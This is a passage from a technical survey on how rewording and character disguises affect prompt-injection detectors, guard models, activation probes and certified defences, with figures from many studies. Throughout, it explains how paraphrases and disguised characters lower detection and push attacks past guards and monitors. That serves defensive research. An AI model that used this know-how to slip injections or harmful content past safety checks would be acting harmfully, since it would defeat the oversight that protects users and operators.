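This comparison assumes that all three rewordings keep the meaning and that the detector flagged both notes that originally scored 0.60. The commands now pass because the encoder maps the new wording to a different position. The operator could catch them by accepting a false-positive rate of 2.5%. The question with a false answer has hardly moved, and the detector still flags it. The false leave balance scored among the clean notes both before and after rewording, and a threshold low enough to catch it would flag about 30% of clean notes. In a paraphrase test on a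 guard model, a lower detection rate alone doesn't show whether rewording moved the inputs or whether they already overlapped with clean ones.

Suppose the encoder gives two texts the same embedding whenever they have the same meaning. Rewording then doesn't change any score. The commands stay at 0.60, so the detector flags them in any wording, and it still flags the question with a false answer too. The false leave balance stays at 0.42 and still passes. Such an encoder would prevent rewording from moving an attack's embedding in among those of the clean texts, but it couldn't help if the embedding was there from the start.

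Real encoders fall short of this ideal. *PTEB* (2025), a benchmark for encoders, uses language models to paraphrase its test sentences before scoring. The average score across the tested encoders fell on 18 of 20 datasets. *PTEB* suggests that short sentences are more sensitive because each word carries more weight, which matters for an agent's memory, where most notes are short. Some of the fall may come from changes in meaning, since human raters found only 70% of the Hausa paraphrase pairs and 84% of the Swahili and French ones similar enough.

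Stability alone is also too easy to achieve. An encoder that gave every text the same embedding would never react to a rewording, but a detector that used it could not tell an attack from a clean text. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) therefore compares two kinds of edit. For a text $x$, let $G_{\text{inv}}$ be a list of edited versions that keep its meaning and $G_{\text{sig}}$ a list of versions that change it, for example through a negation or a different quantity. The selective gap is

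$$\Delta^2(x)=\min_{x'\in G_{\text{sig}}}\|E(x')-E(x)\|^2-\max_{x'\in G_{\text{inv}}}\|E(x')-E(x)\|^2 .$$

It is positive if every listed change of meaning moves the embedding further than every listed rewording does.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) includes a pair of sentences that shows how the gap can be negative. One says that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their embeddings from the SONAR encoder have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raises it to 0.98. In squared distance, adding "very well" moves the embedding by 0.08, but adding both "very well" and the negation moves it by only 0.04. If a reader accepts the first two sentences as equivalent, the gap is at most −0.04.

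*Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) found a similar problem with sentence embeddings made by averaging a language model's vectors for the words in a sentence. Replacing words with synonyms gave almost the same distribution of similarities as replacing them with random words. In one example, police treasure "right relations" with business in the synonym version and "than relations" in the random version. A small change in the embedding is therefore poor evidence that the sentence has kept its meaning.

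An encoder with a large selective gap would place two supplier lists apart if their account numbers differed, but even then the embeddings wouldn't identify the correct number.

One of the six encoders that Gowda tested was trained on paraphrases, so it should be less sensitive to wording. With this encoder, MEMSAD caught all the MINJA notes but none of the InjecMEM notes, and its AUROC for InjecMEM was 0.645. With another encoder, E5-Base, it caught all the notes from both attacks, and its AUROC for InjecMEM was 0.946. Nobody had reworded these notes, so the failure came from their overlap with benign notes, not from a shift in their embeddings. However, the test used only five notes per attack.

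### Small for one encoder, large for another

Researchers who claim that a rewording moved an embedding without changing the meaning need a way to measure meaning, and they often use a second encoder as the reference. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) calculate how far a rewording can move a target model's embedding while moving the reference encoder's embedding only slightly.

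They describe the rewordings of one text by a list of numbers $u$, as if these formed a continuous space with the original at $u=0$. For small $u$, the target's embedding moves by about $J_M u$ and the reference's by about $J_P u$, where the matrices $J_M$ and $J_P$ contain the rates of change. The squared lengths of the two moves are $u^\top A u$ and $u^\top B u$, with

$$A=J_M^\top J_M,\qquad B=J_P^\top J_P .$$

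If the reference allows a move of at most $\eta$, the attacker's problem is to maximise $u^\top A u$ subject to $u^\top B u\le\eta^2$. The solution depends on the largest possible ratio of the two squared lengths,

$$\lambda^*=\max_{u\ne0}\frac{u^\top A u}{u^\top B u},$$

which is the largest generalised eigenvalue, the largest number $\lambda$ for which $Au=\lambda Bu$ has a nonzero solution. The target can move by up to $\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}$.

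Suppose there are two directions of rewording, and both matrices are diagonal:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The ratio is 9/0.25 = 36 along the first direction and 1/1 = 1 along the second. For any mixture of the two, it is a weighted average of 36 and 1, so $\lambda^*=36$ and $\sqrt{\lambda^*}=6$. A rewording that moves the reference by 0.1 can therefore move the target by 0.6, as $u=(0.2,0)$ does, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A rewording along the second direction that moves the reference by 0.1 moves the target by only 0.1.

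If the 0.25 entry were zero, the reference wouldn't react to the first direction, and the ratio would be unbounded. The attacker could then move the target without using any of the allowance. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari exclude this case from their theory and add a small constant to $B$ in their experiments.

A large move doesn't necessarily change the target's decision. A classifier or detector with a linear score reacts only to movement along one direction $w$ in its embedding space. If $w$ has length 1, the largest change in the score is $\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$, where

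$$\Sigma_w=w^\top J_M B^{-1}J_M^\top w\le\lambda^* .$$

In the example, $J_M=\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ gives $\Sigma_w=36w_1^2+w_2^2$. For $w=(0.6,0.8)$, $\Sigma_w=13.6$, so a reference move of 0.1 can change the score by about 0.37. Under the linear model, an input that scores 0.3 above the threshold could fall below it. For $w=(0,1)$, the score would change by at most 0.1, and the detector would still flag the input.

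### Where the local model stops

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, which classifies the sentiment of financial sentences, and used MiniLM, the encoder in Gowda's main experiments, as the reference. They used two versions of the continuous space. In the first, each token is a blend of all the words in the vocabulary. The second starts from real paraphrases, with a median of 35 per sentence, and treats combinations of their movements as further rewordings.

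Rewording affected FinBERT's decision far less than the worst direction in the embedding suggests. The median of $\lambda^*/\Sigma_w$ was about 110 with blended tokens and 30 with paraphrases. Since this is a ratio of squared lengths, the worst move of the embedding was roughly 11 times as large as the worst change in the score with blended tokens, and 5 times as large with paraphrases.

The linear approximation matched the actual movement of the score up to a reference move of about 0.03, measured as a fraction of the median distance between a sentence and its paraphrases. Beyond that, the score moved less than predicted. No real paraphrase in the experiments had a reference move below about 0.25, which is about eight times the distance at which the approximation began to fail. The comparison is rough because the 0.03 comes from blended tokens and the 0.25 from paraphrases.

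Many points in both spaces also correspond to no text. In the test of the linear approximation, each starting token was only about 42% the original word and 58% a blend of the other 30,521 vocabulary items. With paraphrases, the model allows half of one rewording plus half of another, or the reverse of a rewording, and the resulting embedding may not match any sentence. *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space* (2026) builds sentences from fixed templates with interchangeable words. Every point in its data corresponds to a real sentence, but the sentences vary much less than an attacker's rewordings could.

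At the largest allowance, the linear model predicted that the attacker could change FinBERT's answer for about 97% of sentences, but the search through real paraphrases succeeded for about 39%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari report a correlation between predicted and actual distances for 184 of the 185 sentences. They computed it only for sentences with at least one paraphrase that changed the answer, so nearly every sentence had one. The 39% therefore presumably depends on how close to the original the search required a paraphrase to be.

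The linear model was better at ranking sentences by vulnerability, with an AUROC of 0.91 for predicting which sentences had a successful paraphrase within the median distance. But for every sentence it underestimated how far the reference had to move before the answer changed. An operator could use it to choose which inputs to test first but not to set a safe distance.

The gap between 97% and 39% also reflects how few paraphrases the search tried. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the number of random samples needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of directions. With 35 directions, halving the distance between neighbouring samples takes about 34 billion ($2^{35}$) times as many samples. A few dozen failed paraphrases are therefore weak evidence that an input is safe, although a single successful one proves that it is vulnerable.

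## Measured losses under rewording and attempts to repair them

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured how often paraphrases change the decisions of guard models, which are language models that classify another model's answers as safe or unsafe. A guard model scores each answer's safety from 0 to 1 and labels the answer unsafe if the score is below 0.5.

### Guard models and paraphrased answers

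Pinneri and Louizos tested three open guard models in two sizes each. They had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answer prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. The same model then paraphrased each answer and judged whether each paraphrase kept the answer's meaning. The label flip rate is the share of original answers for which at least one accepted paraphrase got the opposite label. The table groups the answers by their original score.

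| Guard model | Flipped, original score up to 0.25 | Flipped, between 0.25 and 0.75 | Flipped, 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips among answers that originally scored 0.25 or less matter most for security, because they turn confident alarms into misses. To flip one of these answers, the paraphrase had to raise its score by at least 0.25, which is a large change. Flips from confidently safe to unsafe, which would cause false alarms, were rare.

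A set of paraphrases counts as flipped if even one of them changes the guard's label, so the flip rate rises with the number of paraphrases in the set. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 10% chance of changing the label, the flip rate would be 65%. The reported rates therefore don't mean that half of all paraphrases get past a guard. The unsafe groups also seem to have been small, since 35.7% and 53.1% match fractions such as 5/14 and 17/32.

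Some flips probably reflect a real change of meaning. Pinneri and Louizos checked their judge on a benchmark of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and 36% of the pairs it accepted fell below the required rating. The share is probably lower for deliberate paraphrases, because only about a quarter of the benchmark pairs met that rating. Accepting only pairs for which the judge was at least 98% confident cut the errors to 8%, but the judge then accepted only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. In one published example, LLaMA Guard 8B scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. Only the first sentence excludes authorised people, so a guard could reasonably score the two differently.

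A smaller test avoids this problem because people wrote and checked the paraphrases, which were all ways of declining to answer. LLaMA Guard 8B was stable on average, giving "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" a mean score of 0.976 across prompts. For at least one prompt, however, its score for that reply differed by 0.99 from its score for a standard refusal, completely reversing the classification.

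### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos's remedy is to fine-tune the guard so that all paraphrases of an answer get the same score. The target score is the 25th percentile of the set if a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the 75th if a few score much lower, and the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetric.

Suppose five paraphrases score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.52, so training towards the mean would teach the guard to classify all five as safe. Training towards the 25th percentile, which is 0.25, would teach it to classify them as unsafe. In the experiments, training towards the mean pushed scores upwards and lowered accuracy, even though it often gave the lowest flip rates.

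The fine-tuning needs no labelled attacks, although the guards were originally trained on labelled examples. Its targets come from the guard's own scores, which limits what the training can correct. If a guard gives most wordings of a harmful answer a high safety score, the training raises the scores of the rest.

Averaged over the three groups in the table, flip rates fell from 28–51% to 7–25%. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, rose by one to three percentage points for five of the six guards and fell by 0.1 for the other. The smaller ShieldGemma had the largest relative gain in consistency, with its flip rate falling from 35.0% to 6.5%, but its accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 49.1%, so it was still wrong about half the time.

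Pinneri and Louizos also tested the guards on styles not seen in training, such as legalese and pirate talk. The flip rate for confidently unsafe answers fell for all six guards, in one case from 85% to 27%. But in 4 of the 18 combinations of guard and score group, the training made flips more common. For confidently safe answers, Granite Guardian 8B's flip rate rose from 18.9% to 26.9%, so its operator might get more false alarms from unusual styles.

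Another reported gain comes from the way the metric groups answers. Temperature scaling, which divides a score's log-odds by a constant, lowered ShieldGemma's flip rate in the middle group from 50% to 3%. But as the paper's appendix proves, the scaling can't change any label at a threshold of 0.5. With the constant of 5 used for ShieldGemma, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.64, so confident answers that rarely flip move into the middle group and lower its flip rate.

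### Disguised characters

An attacker can also keep the text looking the same but change its underlying characters, for example by replacing a Latin letter with a lookalike Cyrillic one or by inserting zero-width characters. Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, trained three small language models to recognise such disguises. They generated 10,000 sentences from templates for each of four classes: clean sentences, sentences with instructions added at the start, sentences with instructions added at the end, and disguised sentences. All three models were 99.3% or 99.4% accurate.

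Mashaido and Das nevertheless report "latent embedding collapse", meaning that some disguised prompts lie among the clean ones in embedding space. In the one model for which they give distances, the closest pair of clean and disguised prompts was 1.02 apart, while pairs of clean prompts were 1.71 apart on average. They conclude that high accuracy can hide a fragile representation.

The smallest distance depends on a single pair, and the other figures suggest a limited overlap. The average distance between clean and disguised prompts was 24.3, with a standard deviation of 4.5, which is about what one would expect if 4% of the disguised prompts lay inside the clean cluster and the rest were about 25 away. An accuracy of 99.3% would allow errors on 2.8% of the disguised prompts if all the errors fell in that class, so many of the disguised prompts in the clean cluster could be the ones the model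 got wrong. Mashaido and Das applied each disguise at random, so some of these prompts may have hardly changed.

Even so, the result matters to an operator who measures distance from clean data, because a low threshold can't separate a prompt inside the clean cluster from clean prompts. The other prompts separated well because of training on labelled disguises, so their separation doesn't show where a general-purpose encoder would place them.

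Many disguises are also easy to remove. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested this on detectors of AI-written text, a related task in which "clean" means written by a person. Deleting zero-width characters restored 97% of the affected documents exactly, and all nine detectors returned to their original detection rates. For look-alike letters, a table of 47 replacements restored detection to between 86% and 104% of its original level. A much larger Unicode table was worse, because it altered 15% of clean documents and raised false alarms for four detectors.

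Cleaning the text in this way cannot undo synonym substitutions, because synonyms are ordinary words. Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in each document. The detection rate of Binoculars, a leading detector, fell from 74% to 30% at a threshold that flagged 1% of clean human documents. Cleaning the text restored none of the altered documents.

### Simulated moves and real paraphrases

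Adversarial training adds altered attacks to a detector's training data, with their labels unchanged. For text, these can be real rewordings, or embeddings shifted directly without checking whether any sentence produces them. Shifting embeddings takes less work, but the previous section's results give reason to doubt that it prepares a detector for real sentences.

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, compared the two. Their detector removes suspicious sentences from documents before an agent, a language model that can use software tools, acts on them. If $q$ is the user's request, $s$ the document and $s_j$ one of its sentences, the detector uses the pair

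$$\big(\phi(s_j),\ \phi([q;s])-\phi([q;s_{-j}])\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder and $s_{-j}$ is the document without that sentence. The second part measures how much the sentence changes the embedding of the request and document together. "Pay the total to this account" may be normal in an invoice that an employee wants to pay, but it is odd in a printer manual.

A small neural network classifies each sentence from this pair. It learned from clean documents and labelled malicious sentences, all generated by a language model. Liu and colleagues then trained it further on a weighted average of two losses,

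$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{altered}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{original}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the altered attacks. For the simulated moves, they shifted each malicious sentence's numbers in the direction that most increased the detector's error, by up to a quarter of their average size. For the paraphrases, they had a language model rewrite each malicious instruction up to three times in each of seven styles.

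The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini as the agent on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and the more complex AgentDyn. In the attacks, another language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, using feedback from the defended agent. The figures for completed tasks come from runs without an attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks successful | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks successful |
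|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| Detector, α = 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Simulated moves, α = 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Simulated moves, α = 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The simulated moves worked almost as well as the paraphrases, even though they may not correspond to any text. At a weight of 0.01, the paraphrases were better on every measure, but by at most 1.4 percentage points. Both kinds of training protected against attacks that adapted to the detector, although neither had included such attacks.

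On AgentDyn, few attacks succeeded at a weight of 0.05, but the agent also completed almost none of its tasks. The smaller losses are harder to judge. When Liu and colleagues raised the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 without adversarial training, the share of AgentDyn tasks completed fell from 36.7% to 23.3%, even though the detector should have removed fewer sentences. The benchmark appears to have only 60 such tasks, so random variation between runs may explain much of this fall. It could also account for some of the apparent loss from light adversarial training.

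Both repairs need labelled attacks, because they work by moving or paraphrasing known malicious sentences. A detector calibrated only on clean data has no such sentences to use. Its operator could add paraphrases of clean texts to the calibration set, which would help control false alarms on reworded clean texts but would give no information about reworded attacks.

### Rewriting inputs before scoring

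Another possible repair is to rewrite every input with a language model and score only the rewritten version. An attacker can choose the original wording but has less control over the rewritten wording. Rewriting might also bring different versions of the same attack closer together. The method needs no labelled attacks.

Shill and Nandi generated five rewrites of each document and scored those instead of the original. They used Fast-DetectGPT, which estimates how much less likely a document becomes when a few of its words change. They tested 100 human documents, 100 machine-written ones, and paraphrased versions of the machine-written ones as attacks. Scoring the rewrites lowered the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81 without the attack and from 0.96 to 0.77 with it. The AUROC of a simpler detector based on average word probability fell from 0.86 to 0.63.

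Detection worsened because rewording lowered the average score of machine-written documents from 4.56 to −0.50 and that of human documents from −0.24 to −1.68, shrinking the gap between them from 4.80 to 1.18. The detector measured word choices, and the rewriter replaced those of both kinds of author with its own. The rewritten machine documents scored lower on average than the original human ones, so an operator who kept the old threshold would have missed nearly all of them.

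A detector of malicious instructions uses a different signal, which rewriting need not remove. A faithful rewrite of "send the file to this address" is still an instruction to send the file. Rewriting can also disable an attack that relies on exact wording, as it did with AgentPoison's trigger in Gowda's test with Mem0. Shill and Nandi's result therefore doesn't rule out the method for prompt injections, but it is a reason not to use it with perplexity or other scores that depend on style.

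Legitimate users sometimes reword their own text, and a threshold set on untouched text may flag them too often. When Shill and Nandi paraphrased human documents, Binoculars flagged 14% of them at a threshold meant to flag 1%. The conformal guarantee wouldn't cover the paraphrased documents, because they aren't exchangeable with the untouched ones.

### Attention inside the model

A detector can measure how the protected model responds to the text instead of measuring the text itself. In a language model, attention weights set how much each token draws on the others. Hung, Ko and colleagues found in *Attention Tracker* that during a prompt injection, some parts of the attention mechanism shift from the original instruction to the injected one. Their detector tracks this shift without training. *RAP-ID*, by Yang, Peng and colleagues, also uses internal signals without training, including whether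 part of the input takes attention away from the operator's instructions.

*Spectral Guardrails* (ICML 2026) makes a stronger claim about attention. It treats tokens as the nodes of a graph and the attention between them as edge weights. A similarly named study of faulty tool calls, *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026), describes how to build such a graph. For each layer, it makes the attention weights symmetric and combines the attention matrices into a single matrix $W$. The graph's Laplacian is $L=D-W$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of each token's total weight. The second-smallest eigenvalue of $L$ is the algebraic connectivity, which is zero if the graph splits into separate pieces.

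For example, suppose two tokens belong to the operator's instruction and two to an injected one. Tokens in the same instruction are connected with strength 1, and tokens in different instructions with strength $w \le 1$. The algebraic connectivity is then $4w$. If $w$ falls from 0.25 to 0.01, because the model has almost stopped connecting the two instructions, the connectivity falls from 1 to 0.04.

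According to *Spectral Guardrails*, a successful injection must make this connectivity collapse. If that is right, rewording can't hide an injection from the test, because any wording that still works would also break up the graph. But the claim covers only injections. It doesn't limit false alarms, because a harmless document that changes subject might also lower the connectivity. It also doesn't cover a changed account number, which contains no instruction and which the model can repeat while doing exactly what the employee asked.

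The supporting experiments used seven models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. A probe that combined several graph measures from each layer had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.99. On the benchmark whose attacks were hardest to recognise from their vocabulary, it reached 0.965, compared with 0.951 for a word-frequency classifier. It also outperformed a fine-tuned text classifier on two of three benchmarks.

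An AUROC of 0.951 from word frequencies means that even this benchmark's attacks contained plenty of telltale words, so the benchmark provides only weak evidence about attacks without such words. A more direct test would reword the attacks, check that they still work, and compare the miss rates before and after rewording at a fixed false-positive rate. The probe, LMM-LR, may also depend on labelled attacks, since "LR" probably stands for logistic regression, which learns from labelled examples.

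### Probes in production

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the activations a language model has already computed, so it adds very little computation. The probes Anthropic and Google built for their own models are trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless use.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. Its predecessor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), learned from large amounts of harmless text and from synthetic examples based on written rules.

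In a trial on production traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Some flagged exchanges may be real attacks, but if attacks are rare, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. For several earlier versions, Cunningham and colleagues chose the threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They used labelled attacks to train the score but only ordinary traffic to set the threshold, and an operator could calibrate any trained detector this way.

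Attackers sometimes beat the earlier system by having the model answer in metaphors or use harmless names for chemicals. A classifier that processes only the answer can't always interpret it correctly, so the new system classifies the answer together with the question. People hired to find jailbreaks found 2 serious failures in 226,000 queries to an early version of this approach, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. The new rate is about half the old one, but if the two systems were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about 25% of the time.

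The final system went through more than 1,700 hours of such testing. Nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives. This is a stronger test than a fixed list of paraphrases, because the testers could reword their attacks as they liked. The result doesn't rule out individual harmful answers getting through. Disguising an attack can also make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Under two such attacks, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

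In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, and also tested them on long prompts, known jailbreaks and automated attacks. Existing probes worked poorly on long prompts, partly because averaging over all the tokens can hide a short harmful passage, as it can with perplexity. The best of the new hand-designed probes instead uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. But longer prompts contain more harmless passages that could score highly, so the operator still has to check for false alarms on long clean prompts.

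Kramár and colleagues also used labelled data to set the threshold, choosing the value that minimised a weighted combination of false alarms and misses on a validation set. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model asked to classify the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the 8% of prompts for which the probe's scores were least decisive, and the probe classified the rest, the error rate was lower than with either alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has deployed such probes for Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

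## Certificates in embedding space and what they cover in text

People searching for jailbreaks test only the wordings they think of, however long they search. A certificate replaces the search with a proof, but the proof covers only a stated set of inputs. Researchers have defined this set by a region of embedding space, a list of permitted edits, or a limit on how many documents may contain arbitrary content.

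### Regions of embedding space

For some scores, a certificate follows from the definition. Suppose a detector scores each text by the distance from its embedding to the nearest clean embedding. If the text's embedding moves by a distance $r$, the score changes by at most $r$. With a threshold of 0.50, the detector will flag an attack that scores 0.62 even if its embedding moves by up to 0.12. The synonym replacements in *LexiMark* moved embeddings by between about 0.045 and 0.57, so this certificate would cover the smallest moves but not the largest. MEMSAD's certified radius likewise depends on a margin between embeddings.

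Suppose a detector computes the score $2x-y$ from an embedding $(x,y)$ and flags scores above 0.3. An attack has the embedding (0.5, 0.3), and we allow each coordinate to vary by up to 0.1 in either direction. Then $x$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and $y$ is between 0.2 and 0.4, so the score is between 0.4 and 1.0. The detector therefore flags all of the infinitely many vectors in this box. A neural network takes more work, because a verifier, the program that does the calculation, must repeat it through all the layers.

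The ranges a verifier calculates can be too wide. If two neurons always have the same output, somewhere between 0 and 1, then the first minus the second plus 0.2 is always 0.2. A verifier that treats the two outputs as unrelated calculates a range from −0.8 to 1.2 and can't prove that the result is positive. More precise verifiers keep track of how outputs are related or split the problem into cases, which takes longer. A box that a verifier fails to prove safe may therefore still be safe. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) compares four verifiers on the same classifier and boxes. The verifiers proved 29%, 57%, 82% and 88% of the boxes safe.

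### The embedding gap

Casadio and colleagues wanted classifiers that reliably recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is a robot or asks it for medical advice. An encoder embeds each question, and a small network with 30 inputs classifies the embedding. The certificates cover only the small network. The researchers drew a box around the embedding of each training question of the relevant kind and tried to prove that the network labels every vector in the box correctly. They then generated rewordings of the training questions and counted how many had embeddings inside at least one box. Most rewordings came from simple rules, such as misspelling a word, deleting one or changing the word order.

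| Box around each question | Robot questions: boxes verified | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical questions: boxes verified | Medical questions: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, each coordinate ±0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cube, each coordinate ±0.05 | 1.8% | 38.5% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Box built from rewordings | 11.7% | 47.7% | 61.6% | 28.7% |
| Same box, network trained on it | 45.1% | 47.7% | 82.2% | 28.7% |

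The small cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no text. On the medical questions, they contained only 10 of 11,209 rewordings. Casadio and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap. An encoder turns every sentence into a vector, but most vectors don't come from any sentence, so a proof about infinitely many vectors may cover only the question at the centre of the cube. Making the cubes ten times as wide multiplies their volume by $10^{30}$ in 30 dimensions. The wider cubes contain many more rewordings, but the verifier can no longer prove most of these cubes safe.

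Building the box from actual rewordings works better. Casadio and colleagues embed a question together with several rewordings of it, rotate the axes to fit the data, and take the smallest box that contains all the points. For the robot questions, these boxes had about the same average volume as the wider cubes, but they contained more of the test rewordings and were easier to verify. Training the network on the hardest vectors in each box raised the verified share further. Only adding the rewordings to the training data didn't help, and on the medical questions it lowered the verified share from 62% to 38%.

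The table counts rewordings in all the boxes, including boxes the verifier couldn't prove safe. If the rewordings were spread evenly, about 22% of the robot rewordings and 24% of the medical ones would be in a verified box after training. The guarantee would then leave out more than three quarters of the rewordings, even though most were small changes to known questions.

In a later experiment, which also used a language model to rephrase the questions, Casadio and colleagues report that verified boxes contained 21.7% of the rewordings of robot questions and 70.6% of those of medical questions. But the numbers of rewordings tested, 44,013 and 15,530, exactly match the numbers generated to build the boxes, so the test appears to have reused those rewordings. Because a box always contains the sentences that define it, reuse would explain why the percentages are so close to the percentages of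 boxes verified, 21.9% and 73.5%. The figures would then be weak evidence of how well the boxes cover new rewordings.

The boxes can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. Two people checked 50 of the language model's rewordings of robot questions. One judged that 20% no longer had the same correct label, and the other put it at 24%. A verified box built from such a rewording guarantees the wrong answer for it. Sentences from the other class rarely fell into verified boxes, affecting at most 3 of the 3,400. One such sentence, "You a chump", fell into a box for questions about being a robot.

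An operator can find the label of any particular text by running the classifier. A certificate adds advance knowledge about untried texts, but with these boxes nobody can list which texts it covers.

### Listed edits

A certificate can avoid the embedding gap by defining its set in terms of words. The earliest such certificates for language, from 2019, used a fixed table of synonyms and calculated ranges like those above. If each word in a ten-word sentence has three permitted synonyms, the set contains $4^{10}$ sentences (just over a million), all of which are real texts.

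From 2020, researchers also used randomised smoothing, which works with larger models because it treats the classifier as a black box. This method makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one, and takes a vote. *CluCERT* (2025) masks some words and replaces them with similar ones, while *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletion at an adaptable rate.

The proof is easiest to follow with masking alone. Suppose an attack has 20 words, and each copy shows four of them, chosen at random, and hides the other 16. The detector flags 90% of these copies. An attacker now replaces two of the words. A copy stays exactly the same if neither of them is among the four that it shows, which has probability

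$$\binom{18}{4}\Big/\binom{20}{4}=\frac{3060}{4845}\approx0.632 .$$

At most 36.8% of the copies can therefore change, so the detector still flags at least 53.2% of them. This is enough to win the vote whatever the two new words are, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector. With three replaced words, up to 50.9% of the copies can change, so the detector may flag as few as 39.1%, and the guarantee no longer holds.

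According to *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), such a certificate holds if the correct class keeps at least half of the probability for every text within the stated distance. Instead of using one half, the operator of a clean-data detector could treat the share of flagged copies as the anomaly score and set the threshold by the conformal rule. If clean texts allowed a threshold of 0.35, the detector would still flag the attack after any three replacements.

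A long text has too many possible copies for smoothing to classify them all, so the system has to estimate the vote from a sample. The methods that Casadio and colleagues list take a lot of computation, with at least 5,000 copies per text, and their certificates have a small probability of being wrong.

The other drawback is lower accuracy, because the detector has to work on damaged text. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), randomly replacing 10% of the text lowered a classifier's accuracy from 100% to 75.7%, and replacing half lowered it to 3.8%. Masking may do less harm, since it doesn't add misleading words. Accuracy was 88.8% when the random replacements affected half of an added suffix and left the original prompt unchanged. That version suits attacks that append a string to a request, but not poisoned documents, where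 the attacker controls every word.

An attacker who rewords freely soon leaves the certified set. Changing the 11-word sentence "Staff may carry five days of leave into the next year" to "Employees can take up to five unused days of leave over into the following year" takes four replacements and four insertions. The masking argument doesn't cover even one insertion, because the two texts then have different lengths. Random deletion can cover insertions, because an inserted word has no effect on copies that don't include it. But even if each copy omits 80% of the words, eight edits can change up to $1-0.8^8$, or 83%, of the copies, which is enough to overturn the vote.

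The set also includes edits that change the meaning. Suppose the detector classifies the genuine supplier list as clean, and a certificate guarantees that this label stays the same if any single word is replaced. The detector will then miss the copy with one false account number.

### Counting sources

The two kinds of certificate above limit how far the attacker can move a text. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead limits the number of documents the attacker controls, and allows those documents to contain anything. Its system, RobustRAG, has the language model answer the question from each retrieved document separately, then combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of any one document, without trying to detect which documents are poisoned.

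Suppose an employee asks how many days of leave carry over, and the assistant retrieves ten documents, of which at most two are poisoned. It answers from each document separately, and seven of the answers are "five" and three are "ten". Even if both poisoned documents support "five", five of the eight genuine ones do too, so the winning answer always has the support of most of the genuine documents.

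This argument holds whatever the poisoned documents say. A poisoned document can copy the employee's question, include hidden commands or read like an ordinary memo, but it still has only one vote. It also can't influence the answers from the other documents, because the model processes each document separately. The argument does depend on how many documents are poisoned. If there were four instead of two, the genuine documents could be split three to three, and the vote would prove nothing.

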